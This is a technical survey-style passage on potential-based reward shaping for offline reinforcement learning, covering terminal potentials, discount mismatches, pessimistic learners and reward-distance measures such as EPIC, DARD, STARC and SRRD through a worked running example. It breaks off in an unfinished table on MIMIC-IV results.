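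Setting Φ(M) = 0.5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere encourages the same progress safely. The label for "go" becomes 0.45, the label for "finish" becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the label for "back" becomes −0.5. Finishing is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, as before. Each loop adds 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, because the discounted penalty for "back" cancels the reward for "go".

Klassen quotes a well-known failure from a 1998 experiment, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise riding away from it. As a result, the cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

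### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have the potential-based form, then for some transition probabilities and some original reward, no optimal policy of the relabelled problem is optimal in the original one. So when the dynamics and the original reward are unknown, only additive rewards of the potential-based form are guaranteed to avoid this failure.

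A bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless in a particular problem. Suppose the bonus for entering M is b instead of 0.5. At M, finishing is worth 1, while going back for one more bonus before finishing is worth 0.9 × (b + 0.9). Finishing is better as long as b is below about 0.21. If the action "back" did not exist, a bonus of any positive size would be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, a larger set than the potential-based changes.

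Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, try to use this extra freedom. Their method separately estimates each action's value under the original reward and under the bonus, and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is preferred. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, this learned better than an exploration bonus alone, whereas three earlier methods with optimality guarantees did not. The approach is close to circular for offline relabelling, because it needs reliable values for every action under the original reward, and anyone who had those could already choose the best action.

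### Final states and constant shifts

The table below gives the returns of three policies in the running example under several relabellings. Potentials not listed in a row are 0.

| Relabelling | Go, finish | Go, back, repeated | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.5 on entering M | 1.4 | 2.63 | 0 |
| Φ(M) = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Φ(X) = 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 added at every step | 1.28 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
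| Φ(M) = 3, labels computed with a discount of 1 | 1.2 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Φ(M) = 0.5, negative labels raised to 0 | 0.9 | 2.37 | 0 |
| Φ(M) changed from 0.5 to 0.2 during labelling | 1.17 | 1.42 | 0 |

With Φ(X) = 1.2, quitting earns 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and no later step subtracts it. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) traces this failure to the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) in a trajectory of N steps. In its example, one goal has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The second goal has the higher shaped return whenever γ is above 10/99.

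The solution is to set Φ to 0 at every state where a trajectory ends. The last transition still has a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which cancels the potential built up before it. An earlier proposal set the last transition's shaping reward to zero, and Grześ explains why that fails. In the running example, if Φ(M) = −1.2 and "finish" is unshaped, "go" gets a shaping reward of −1.08 that is never cancelled, so finishing is worth −0.18 and quitting is better.

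Giving all end states the same nonzero potential can also change which policy is best, because the leftover term depends on when the trajectory ends and whether it ends at all. With a potential of −1.2 at both G and X, finishing has a return of 0.9 − 0.81 × 1.2 ≈ −0.07, which is lower than the return of 0 from looping forever.

This condition is still easy to miss. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress scores as potentials and claim that the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the scores are. They check this on a problem with three states, where the best return is 0.9. With Φ = 1 everywhere, they report a shaped return of 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, so they did not set the final state's potential to zero. Doing so would have given −0.1. The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they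 tried. However, a potential of −3 at the final state and 0 elsewhere would have lowered the value of reaching that state to −1.53, below the −0.47 for moving back and forth forever.

Adding a constant c to every reward is harmless when trajectories never terminate, but it can change which behaviour is best when they do. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding c equals shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), which is −2 for c = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. End states need a potential of 0, so a transition into G or X should receive an added 2 instead of 0.2. This 2 is the discounted value of receiving 0.2 per step forever. With this correction, finishing is worth 2.9 and both alternatives are worth 2.0. Without it, finishing is worth only 1.28, less than the 2.0 from looping endlessly.

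The error is common in data preparation, since subtracting the mean reward shifts every reward by the same constant. Reward models fitted to preferences between equally long segments carry the same risk. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number is safe.

### Discounts, clipping and time limits

The discount in the shaping formula must match the learner's. If the labels use γ′ and the learner uses γ, each step adds a bonus of (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′) for visiting s′. This mistake is easy to make with progress scores, because the obvious label is new progress minus old progress, which sets γ′ = 1. If the learner uses γ = 0.9 and Φ(M) = 3, each entry into M adds a net 0.3, which is enough to make looping the best policy. With Φ(M) = 0.5, the net bonus is only 0.05 and does no harm in this example. When γ′ = 1, the bonus also shrinks as γ approaches 1.

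Raising negative labels to 0 in preprocessing breaks the cancellation even when the formula is right. "Back" then no longer cancels the earlier shaping reward, and looping with Φ(M) = 0.5 is worth 0.45 / 0.19 ≈ 2.37. The conservative labels of Hu and colleagues include such a clipping step, so any shaping term has to be added after it.

Negative labels can look like mistakes even when they are correct. Müller and Kudenko show that, with positive potentials, a step that raises the potential by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ receives a negative shaping reward. At Φ(s) = 10 and γ = 0.9, this happens for any increase below 1.11. Changing those labels or filtering out the transitions removes part of the sum that the guarantee depends on.

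Time limits create further end states. Suppose an episode stops after three steps and Φ(M) = 3. The sequence "go, back, go" ends at M and has a return of 0.729 × 3 ≈ 2.19, more than finishing. Grześ therefore sets the potential to 0 wherever a trajectory stops, but keeps that state's usual potential in trajectories that continue. In a fixed dataset, this can give the same transition two different labels, so the state should include the time remaining.

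If the recording stops but the task continues, the potential should keep its usual value. Many offline learners bootstrap in this case, adding their own estimate of the next state's value. That estimate is already lower by Φ(s′), and the γΦ(s′) in the label offsets the difference. The potential should be 0 exactly where the learner treats the future value as 0. Discounting alone is a weak safeguard against a nonzero final potential, since with γ = 0.99, 37% of it remains after 100 steps.

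### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes an extension in which the potential also depends on the action. The added reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. This lowers Q by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the learner has to add it back before choosing one. In the running example, suppose someone encourages finishing by setting Φ(M, finish) = 0.8. The relabelled value of "finish" falls from 1 to 0.2, while "back" stays at 0.81, so a learner that skips the correction picks "back". The correction requires Φ, so a file of relabelled rewards isn't enough to train on.

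Potentials can also change with time, provided that each transition uses the potential of the time it reaches:

γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t)

The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* prove the guarantee for tasks with a fixed number of steps and show that every policy's value in state s at time t shifts by Φ(s, t). They allow a nonzero potential at the final step but subtract it from the final reward, which has the same effect as setting it to zero.

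The rule also applies to anything else the potential depends on. Hounwanou and colleagues score each state relative to a current subgoal g and add γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g) to the reward. When the subgoal changes to g′, the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′) instead of Φ(s′, g), and the difference remains in the return. If s′ scores 1 on the subgoal just completed and 0.2 on the new one, the agent keeps a bonus of 0.8γ. Their formula therefore lacks the claimed invariance when subgoals change. Using g′ in the first term would fix this.

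Dynamic potential-based advice takes an arbitrary bonus and learns a potential whose differences reproduce it. Behboudian and colleagues show that this can change the optimal policy even if the potential starts at zero, which the method's inventors had claimed was enough to preserve it. The values are off by the current potential rather than the initial one, and once the potential has converged, the shaping reward is on average the original bonus. A corrected version preserved the optimal policy but no longer sped up learning. Behboudian and colleagues propose an alternative that steers the agent directly towards the advice at first and reduces this influence to zero during training.

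For a fixed dataset, the practical rule is to finish training Φ and then label every transition with the same version. If Φ(M) is 0.5 when someone labels "go" but 0.2 when they label "back" and "finish", each loop adds a net reward of 0.27 and looping becomes the best policy.

### Pessimistic learners

The theorem is about the true optimal policy, whereas an offline learner maximises a pessimistic estimate. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on how the estimate is made pessimistic.

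The theorem holds for any rewards and transition probabilities, so it also covers a learner that keeps a separate value for each state–action pair and subtracts a penalty based on how often the pair occurs. Subtracting a fixed penalty from each reward produces another Markov decision process, with rewards r − penalty and the transition frequencies of the log. The shaping terms cancel exactly even in a small dataset, because the same logged next states are used to compute both the shaping rewards and the value estimates.

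D2 confirms this with a penalty of 1/√(1 + n) for a pair that occurs n times. At M, the penalised values are 0.89 for "finish" and 0.41 for "back". With Φ(M) = 1.2, they become −0.31 and −0.79, so the gap is still 0.48. But the penalty must not depend on the labels, and some methods scale it by the range of rewards, which shaping changes.

The result is different if the learner uses an absolute floor, assigning a value of 0 to every action missing from the dataset. In the running example this is a cautious choice, because no return is below 0. D1 never contains "back", so at M the learner compares 1 for "finish" with 0 for "back" and finishes. If Φ(M) = 1.2, with the end states correctly at 0, the label for "finish" becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1.2 = −0.2. The floor for "back" is still 0, so the learner now prefers "back". At S it values "go" at 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.08, so it loops forever and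 earns an original return of 0.

The general reason is that a relabelled value equals the original value minus Φ(s). A floor of c on relabelled values is therefore the same as a floor of c + Φ(s) on the original ones. At M the learner in effect assumes that the unseen action is worth 1.2, more than any policy can achieve. A logged action survives only if

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) > c

which here requires Φ(M) < 1. Replacing the floor with c − Φ(s) restores the guarantee. The fault also depends on the log, since D2 contains "back" and gives it a relabelled value of −0.39.

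This makes the usual advice on choosing Φ risky for offline work. Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value function V\* as the potential, which, as Klassen notes, makes every state's relabelled optimal value zero. In a learner with a floor of 0, the best action would then tie with any unseen one. Grześ cites a result in favour of potentials at or above V\* for online learners that explore by treating unknown states as good, but a pessimistic learner with a fixed floor needs potentials below V\*.

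### Initial values and neural networks

A learner may behave as if it had a floor even when nobody wrote one. Müller and Kudenko build on Wiewiora's earlier result that learning from shaped rewards with initial values Q₀ is equivalent to learning from the original rewards with initial values Q₀ + Φ. In online learning, the effect of this difference in initial values fades as the agent tries every action. With a fixed dataset, a tabular learner never updates the value of an action missing from the data, so that value stays at Q₀. If Q₀ = 0, this is the same floor as in the previous example.

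A constant shift has a similar effect. With initial values of zero, adding c to every reward is equivalent to starting at −c/(1 − γ) on the original scale. A shift of 0.2 at γ = 0.9 starts unseen actions at −2, which is pessimistic. A negative shift makes their starting values optimistic. A positive shift can therefore help an offline learner stay within the data, but it also introduces the termination problem. Müller and Kudenko criticise earlier work on reward shifts by Sun and colleagues for missing this point.

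Even online, the initial values can strongly affect learning. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a grid of 25 by 25 cells with Φ = V\*, in theory the most informative potential. With initial values of 1 or −1, it did not converge within 100,000 steps. With 0 it converged quickly but took much longer to stabilise, and 0.01 solved that problem. They recommend shifting the potential by a constant to suit the initial values, except at end states. This creates a large reward or penalty on transitions into end states, so they consider the method less suitable for short episodes or tasks where it matters how an episode ends. The experiments show that the guarantee does not cover learning speed, but they used online learners and so do not measure the offline effect.

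With a neural network, the values of unseen actions come from generalisation, and the network has to fit Q − Φ instead of Q, which can be harder if Φ jumps between similar states. The effect of shaping also depends on the learner's other terms. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalises high values for unlogged actions relative to the logged action in the same state, so Φ(s) cancels. TD3+BC balances value against imitation by dividing the value term by the average size of the Q-values. Shaping changes this average, so the same potential can push the policy towards or away from the logged behaviour.

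### When the original criterion is at fault

A potential-based change preserves the optimal policy of the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, object to strict invariance for this reason. In intensive care, the base reward is usually survival or death. Preserving its optimal policy makes sense only if mortality already defines ideal treatment, and they argue that it does not, because a policy could pursue survival through excessive intervention.

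Their method, medR, keeps the potential but drops the base reward and subtracts a treatment cost C(a):

r̃ = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

A language model writes the code for Φ. This function scores how close vital signs and laboratory results are to healthy values, gives old measurements less weight, and decays over time to discourage long stays.

Telescoping shows what this reward asks for. Over N steps it adds up to

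γᴺΦ(s_N, N) − Φ(s₀, 0) − λ Σₜ γᵗC(aₜ)

The policy is therefore judged on the patient's final measured condition minus the penalty for treatment. A nonzero final potential is an error in ordinary shaping, but here it is the only term that reflects the patient's health. Setting it to zero, as standard advice recommends, would make the best policy the one with the smallest treatment penalty, whatever happened to the patient. Death has no separate term and counts only through its effect on the last measurements.

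Xu and colleagues report off-policy scores 60% to 77% higher than those of clinicians on three intensive-care tasks. These scores do not settle the dispute, which is about what should count as good treatment. They are right that shaping cannot repair a bad criterion, but the guarantee can still be kept. One can first put the treatment cost into the original criterion, where clinicians can argue about λ, and then add a potential-based term with zero final potential. The guarantee then applies to the revised criterion, so a badly written Φ cannot change the objective.

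### Changing rewards and discounts together

Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics*, give up exact invariance for a different reason, which is to make learning easier. Offline learners often become unstable because they bootstrap from value estimates that are themselves inaccurate. Their method, HUBL, partly replaces these estimates with returns that the log actually contains. For each transition it computes h(s′), the discounted return from the next state to the end of the logged trajectory, and writes

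r̃ = r + γλh(s′) and γ̃ = γ(1 − λ)

into the dataset. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to trust the log. Geng and colleagues tried a constant λ and two rules that raise it for trajectories with higher returns.

HUBL is closely related to a discount mismatch. If h depends only on the state and λ is constant, adding h as a potential at the reduced discount γ̃ turns HUBL's label into r + γh(s′) − h(s). This is the correct potential-based label for the original discount γ, but the learner uses the smaller γ̃, so the optimal policy can change.

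How much this matters depends on the log. In D1, every trajectory that reaches M finishes, so h(M) = 1. With λ = 0.5, "go" has a label of 0.45 and a discount of 0.45, so going and finishing is worth 0.45 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.9, which is correct. In D2, some trajectories go back first, which lowers the average of h(M) to 0.962 and the value of going and finishing to about 0.88. At λ = 1, the learner judges each action entirely by what the logging policy did next. According to Geng and colleagues, more blending introduces bias but makes the problem easier to solve from limited data. Lowering the discount without adding h also avoids some bootstrapping, but they find it can be too pessimistic.

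HUBL improved four offline learners by an average of 9% across 27 benchmark datasets, and by more than 50% on some datasets where the base learner was inconsistent. No independent group seems to have replicated these results.

### Potentials estimated from confounded data

V\* is an attractive potential, but estimating it from the log goes wrong if the data are confounded, meaning that whoever acted responded to something the log does not record and that also affected the results. For example, a doctor may have responded to how ill a patient looked.

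Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, illustrate this with a walking robot that takes small or big steps. The right step depends on a disturbance that the demonstrators can see and the learner cannot. At the starting position, the true optimal value is 5.0 when the robot is unstable and 5.5 when it is stable, so a good potential gives a reward of 0.5 for becoming stable. Standard estimates from a competent demonstrator's log are 10 for both states, which gives no reward for becoming stable. Estimates from an incompetent demonstrator's log are −23 and −42, which gives a penalty of 19, and more data from the same demonstrators would not correct either set of estimates.

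Their remedy is to compute an upper bound on V\* instead of an estimate. For each action in a state, let p be the share of logged visits to that state in which the action was taken. The action's value is bounded by giving weight p to the logged rewards and next states, and weight 1 − p to the highest possible reward and the best possible next state. The state's bound is the largest of these values over all actions. With several logs, each gives a valid bound, and the smallest is the most informative.

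*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends this to robots with continuous movements, where counting actions is impossible. It replaces the maximum over actions with an average over logged actions, and the best possible next state with the best one nearby. Both replacements can lower the result, so the practical version no longer guarantees an upper bound, but it outperformed unshaped training and shaping that ignored the confounding in simulated tasks with hidden sensor readings.

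Both methods use the potentials to guide a learner that then interacts with the environment, where a poor potential mainly slows learning. A purely offline learner cannot correct the resulting errors through interaction, and its estimates of rewards and transitions suffer from the same confounding, which shaping cannot remove. Upper bounds can also cause errors when unseen actions are given a fixed floor value. In the running example, V\*(M) is 1, so 1.2 is a valid upper bound, but using it as the potential made a learner with a floor of 0 abandon "finish" for an action it had never seen.

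## Testing whether a relabelled dataset has potential-based form

A designer who writes a shaping term can check from its formula whether it is potential-based. Often, though, the new labels are only numbers from a reward model, a language model or someone else's preprocessing script, with no formula to check. If the log has both the old and the new reward for each transition, the change can be tested directly.

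### Fitting a potential to the change

Let d = r̃ − r be the change in a transition's reward. If the change is potential-based, some Φ satisfies

d = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on every logged transition, with Φ = 0 wherever a trajectory ends. This gives one linear equation per transition and one unknown per non-terminal state, and least squares finds the Φ that comes closest to solving them all. The figure to report is the unexplained share:

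Σ (d − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s))² / Σ d²

The ratio is 0 for a potential-based change and 1 if no potential explains any of the change. The denominator uses d itself, not its deviation from the mean, because a constant shift is a real change when trajectories end. This test is built from the theorem of Ng and colleagues and is not an established procedure, so the figures below come from the running example rather than published experiments.

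The naive bonus has d = 0.5 for "go" and d = 0 for everything else. On D1, the equations are

- go: 0.9Φ(M) − Φ(S) = 0.5
- quit: −Φ(S) = 0
- finish: −Φ(M) = 0

These three equations contradict one another. With each distinct transition counted once, the best fit is Φ(S) ≈ −0.18 and Φ(M) ≈ 0.16, and the unexplained share is 36%. D2 adds a fourth equation, 0.9Φ(S) − Φ(M) = 0 for "back", which raises the unexplained share to 60%.

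The contradiction is easier to see along whole paths, because the shaping terms telescope and each path from S determines a value for Φ(S). "Quit" requires Φ(S) = 0, and "go, finish" requires Φ(S) = −0.5. The loop "go, back" returns to S with a discounted change of 0.5, which requires (0.81 − 1)Φ(S) = 0.5, or Φ(S) ≈ −2.63. D1 contains two of these paths, and D2 contains all three.

With an unexplained share of 36%, the naive bonus is no closer to potential-based form than random noise. If the changes are independent noise, the expected unexplained share is (n − k)/n, where n is the number of distinct transitions and k is the number of fitted potentials. This is 33% on D1 and 50% on D2.

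Weighting each transition by its frequency would give 30% on D1 and 32% on D2. The increase almost disappears because "back", which makes the loop possible, is rare in D2. This is why counting each distinct transition once is preferable.

The share depends on the form of a change, not its size. A bonus of 0.1 for entering M also leaves 60% unexplained on D2, but it is too small to make looping worthwhile. When the share is large, the theorem's guarantee does not apply, and the evaluator has to check another way whether the best policy has changed.

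The terminal potentials must be fixed at zero, because if Φ(G) and Φ(X) are free, the fit to the naive bonus is perfect on both datasets. On D2, the fit sets Φ(S) and Φ(G) to about −2.63, Φ(M) to −2.37 and Φ(X) to −2.92. The negative terminal potentials penalise every trajectory that ends, which is why looping has become the best policy.

### Logs on which any change passes

Fixing the terminal potentials is not enough if the logged paths never rejoin. Suppose no state occurs in more than one place in the log. One can then start at the end of each trajectory, where Φ = 0, and work backwards with

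Φ(s) = γΦ(s′) − d

If no state repeats in the data, fitting a separate potential to each logged state will match any change in reward perfectly, even random numbers. Φ(s) is then minus the discounted sum of the changes from s onwards, and a contradiction can arise only if two logged paths pass through the same state and give it different sums. Camera images and precise sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so this version of the test is useless on such data.

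One remedy is to represent Φ with a neural network, which has to give similar values to similar states. A flexible network can still memorise a value for each training state, so the unexplained share has to be measured on whole held-out trajectories, as with reward models. The held-out share can exceed 100% if the fitted Φ predicts the changes worse than a constant zero would.

Held-out trajectories expose memorisation, but a bonus that is not potential-based can still pass the test if the log contains too little variation in actions. Suppose the log contains only the 60 trajectories "go, finish". Then Φ(S) = −0.5 and Φ(M) = 0 fit the naive bonus exactly, and would also fit any number of new trajectories from the same policy. The same happens whenever the logging policy and the environment are both deterministic, because the discounted sum of future changes is then a function of the state.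 Minus that function is a valid potential, which a network can learn and generalise. The test has power only where the log contains different actions from the same state, or from states so similar that Φ should hardly differ between them.

The variety in D2's extra trajectories makes it possible to test a potential fitted on D1. The potential fitted to the naive bonus on D1 predicts a change of −0.32 for "back", but the actual change is 0. With the correct shaping term, where Φ(M) = 0.5, the potential fitted on D1 predicts −0.5 for "back", which matches the actual change exactly.

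With a table of potentials, n − k is the number of independent constraints the data impose, which is 1 for D1 and 2 for D2. A network has no such simple count, so the evaluator can add a bonus that is known not to be potential-based to the original rewards and run the test with the same network and the same split. If this bonus also passes, a pass for the real labels is only weak evidence that they have potential-based form.

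### EPIC and the removal of shaping

The direct test shows only whether two sets of labels differ by shaping. Reward distances also measure how far apart two reward functions are once shaping has been removed. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced the first of these distances, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They wanted to evaluate a learned reward without training a policy, partly because a policy trained on a wrong reward can still behave well. In their example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C instead of B.

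EPIC first converts each reward function to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are independent random states from one distribution, and A is a random action. Shaping drops out of this expression. If m is the average potential, shaping contributes

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term
- γ²m − γΦ(s′) to the second
- Φ(s) − γm to the third
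- γm − γ²m to the fourth

and these add up to 0.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and turns it into the Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have a distance of 0. The distance is 0.71 for uncorrelated canonical rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

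Correlation is also unaffected by constant shifts. That is correct in the setting of Gleave and colleagues, where trajectories never end, but misleading for a log of finished episodes. In the running example, adding 0.2 to every reward gives an EPIC distance of 0, even though it makes looping the best policy. A nonzero potential at X can go undetected in the same way. One can avoid this by modelling each end state as a state that leads to itself forever, and including those self-transitions with a reward of 0 in both versions.

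More basically, the canonical form needs a reward for every combination of state, action and next state. The running example has four states and four actions, so there are 64 combinations, and D2 contains four of them. A formula or a reward model can supply numbers for the rest, but Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that many of these transitions are physically impossible. Their example is a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data resemble such a transition, so a reward model's output for it is arbitrary, and EPIC averages that output into the canonical reward of ordinary transitions.

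### DARD and the use of dynamics

Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels, and most of the rewards come from transitions that can occur. Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on two simulated tasks, one with several moving agents and one with a robot arm. They report that, for learned rewards, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies much better than earlier measures did.

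The last term is still a problem because it pairs a successor of s with a successor of s′. For the transition from S to M, S′ can be M or X and S″ can be G or S. Half of these pairs start at X, where the trajectory has already ended. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch but found that learned rewards were fairly insensitive to it. In offline work, the environment model also has to come from the log, so it is least reliable for actions the log lacks.

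### STARC and bounds in both directions

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from the only three kinds of reward change that preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment: potential-based shaping, positive scaling, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. The third kind matters for the least-squares test when the same action can lead to several next states, because a harmless relabelling may then leave errors in the fit to individual transitions. Averaging both sides of the equation over the logged outcomes of each state–action pair addresses this.

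A STARC distance (for "standardised reward comparison") removes all three changes. One of its canonical forms is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′) − V^π(s)]

where S′ is the next state and V^π(s) is the expected return from s under R when following some fixed policy π. The method then divides each canonical reward by its own size and measures the distance between the results. With the usual Euclidean norm, the distance runs from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart.

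Skalse and colleagues prove that for a Euclidean norm there is exactly one canonical form of minimal size. They obtain it by projecting the reward at right angles to all the harmless additive changes. The least-squares test works similarly, but it projects the difference between two rewards and uses only the logged transitions.

STARC distances come with bounds in both directions. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under rewards R₁ and R₂. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

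J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U that depends on the environment but not on the two rewards. Conversely, there is always some such pair of policies for which the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂), with L another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

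Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC for having neither guarantee. EPIC does have an upper bound, but it scales with the size of the reward function and not with the range of returns that policies can achieve. If a reward is very large but all policies earn nearly the same return, the bound allows a loss as large as the whole range of returns. The EPIC distance between two rewards can also be positive when they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues also object that DARD has no proven bound and that impossible transitions still affect it. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible transition still have a positive DARD distance if they differ on the impossible ones.

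We can compute STARC by hand for the running example. We assume π chooses each logged action in a state with equal probability. On D2, the canonical original reward is 0.28 for "go", −0.28 for "quit", 0.37 for "finish" and −0.37 for "back". With the naive bonus, these become 0.60, −0.60, 0.23 and −0.23. After rescaling, the distance between the two rewards is 0.54. The table compares this with other relabellings.

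| Relabelling | Unexplained share, D1 | Unexplained share, D2 | STARC distance, D1 | STARC distance, D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(M) = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.5 on entering M | 36% | 60% | 0 | 0.54 |
| Φ(X) = 1.2 | 36% | 40% | 2 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 added at every step | 10% | 40% | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 added on "back" only | no change | 60% | 0 | 0.29 |

The two tests disagree about the naive bonus on D1. Without "back", the only real choice is between "go" and "quit", and the bonus leaves their order unchanged, so a STARC distance of 0 is correct for policies that stay within D1. Least squares leaves 36% unexplained because it does not allow for scaling. One can add a scale factor to the fit,

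r̃ = λr + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and on D1 this fits perfectly with λ ≈ 1.56. On D2 it still leaves 54% of the change unexplained. The factor has to be positive. The relabelling with Φ(X) = 1.2 also fits perfectly on D1, but with λ = −0.2, which means that the preference between finishing and quitting has reversed.

The last column shows why a fixed threshold on the distance can mislead. The best policy under each of the four faulty relabellings earns a return of 0 under the original reward, yet the distances range from 0.29 to 1.50. The constant U in the bound has to cover the worst of these cases, and nobody knows its value for a realistic task.

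In larger experiments, STARC did track losses better than its predecessors. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions, and computed each distance's correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance described above. Using sums of absolute values instead of the Euclidean norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while a poor choice of norms reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052.

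With continuous states, distances estimated from samples can be far off. On Reacher, a simulated task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. Skalse and colleagues suspect that summing absolute values added all the noise to the estimated distance. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, so they could still help someone choose between candidate relabellings, but an estimate of 0.90 on its own would make a harmless relabelling look seriously flawed.

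### Missing transitions and SRRD

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, measured how missing transitions affect EPIC. They used eight states, one action and γ = 0.5. Every transition had a reward of 1 plus shaping from random potentials of up to 20 in size. All these rewards are equivalent, so the canonical reward of a given transition should be the same for every draw of the potentials. Over 1,000 draws, its standard deviation was

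- 0 with all transitions present
- 2.84 with about 33% missing
- 7.36 with about 77% missing

The errors are several times larger than the unshaped reward. They arise because the usual estimate adds up the available rewards but divides by the number there would be if none were missing. This treats each missing reward as 0, so the shaping terms no longer cancel.

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), uses more terms:

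C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ the non-terminal states that follow s. S₃ contains every state in which a logged transition starts, and S₄, S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow those in S₃, S₁ and S₂, respectively. In the first six terms, each state is paired with one that follows it, so the log is likely to contain the transition. The last two terms can also pair states that don't follow one another, but S₁ is a subset of S₄ and S₂ is a subset of S₃, so the log should contain at least some of the required transitions.

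Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the shaping that remains when transitions are missing, relative to the size of the canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that the two rewards differ only by shaping and that both samples contain the same transitions, including almost all of those the environment's dynamics allow.

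The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. The proof allows all three methods the same worst-case leftover shaping, 2M, and then divides it by Z times the number of reward terms still in use, which is six for SRRD, three for DARD and two for EPIC. SRRD has the smallest bound because it has the most terms, but adding terms does not by itself remove any shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues concede that the bounds may not predict how the methods rank in practice.

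The experiments are more convincing. On a 20 by 20 grid, and on a similar task with moving obstacles, the researchers measured the distance between a reward and a shaped copy, using separate samples from each. SRRD approached the correct value of 0 at lower coverage than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the samples contained less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, however long the agent ran. EPIC then did almost as badly as a plain correlation with no step to remove shaping. Real logs resemble this case because, in most environments, the agent cannot move directly between the great majority of state pairs.

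Two changes to the estimates can be useful with any of the distances. Dividing by the number of rewards present instead of the number expected generally gave more accurate results on sparse data. Filling in missing rewards by regression helped when the rewards were polynomials of the state and action, but made the estimates worse when the rewards were random or sinusoidal.

For larger domains, Nyanhongo and colleagues instead tested whether a reward function's nearest neighbours came from the same agent. They inferred the reward functions from the behaviour of several agents or wrote them by hand. Across seven domains and four sources of rewards, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. With hand-specified rewards in the strategy game StarCraft II, SRRD identified the agent 76.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for EPIC. The gains were smaller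 on MIMIC-IV, a database of emergency and intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital.

| Source of the MIMIC-IV rewards | Plain correlation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
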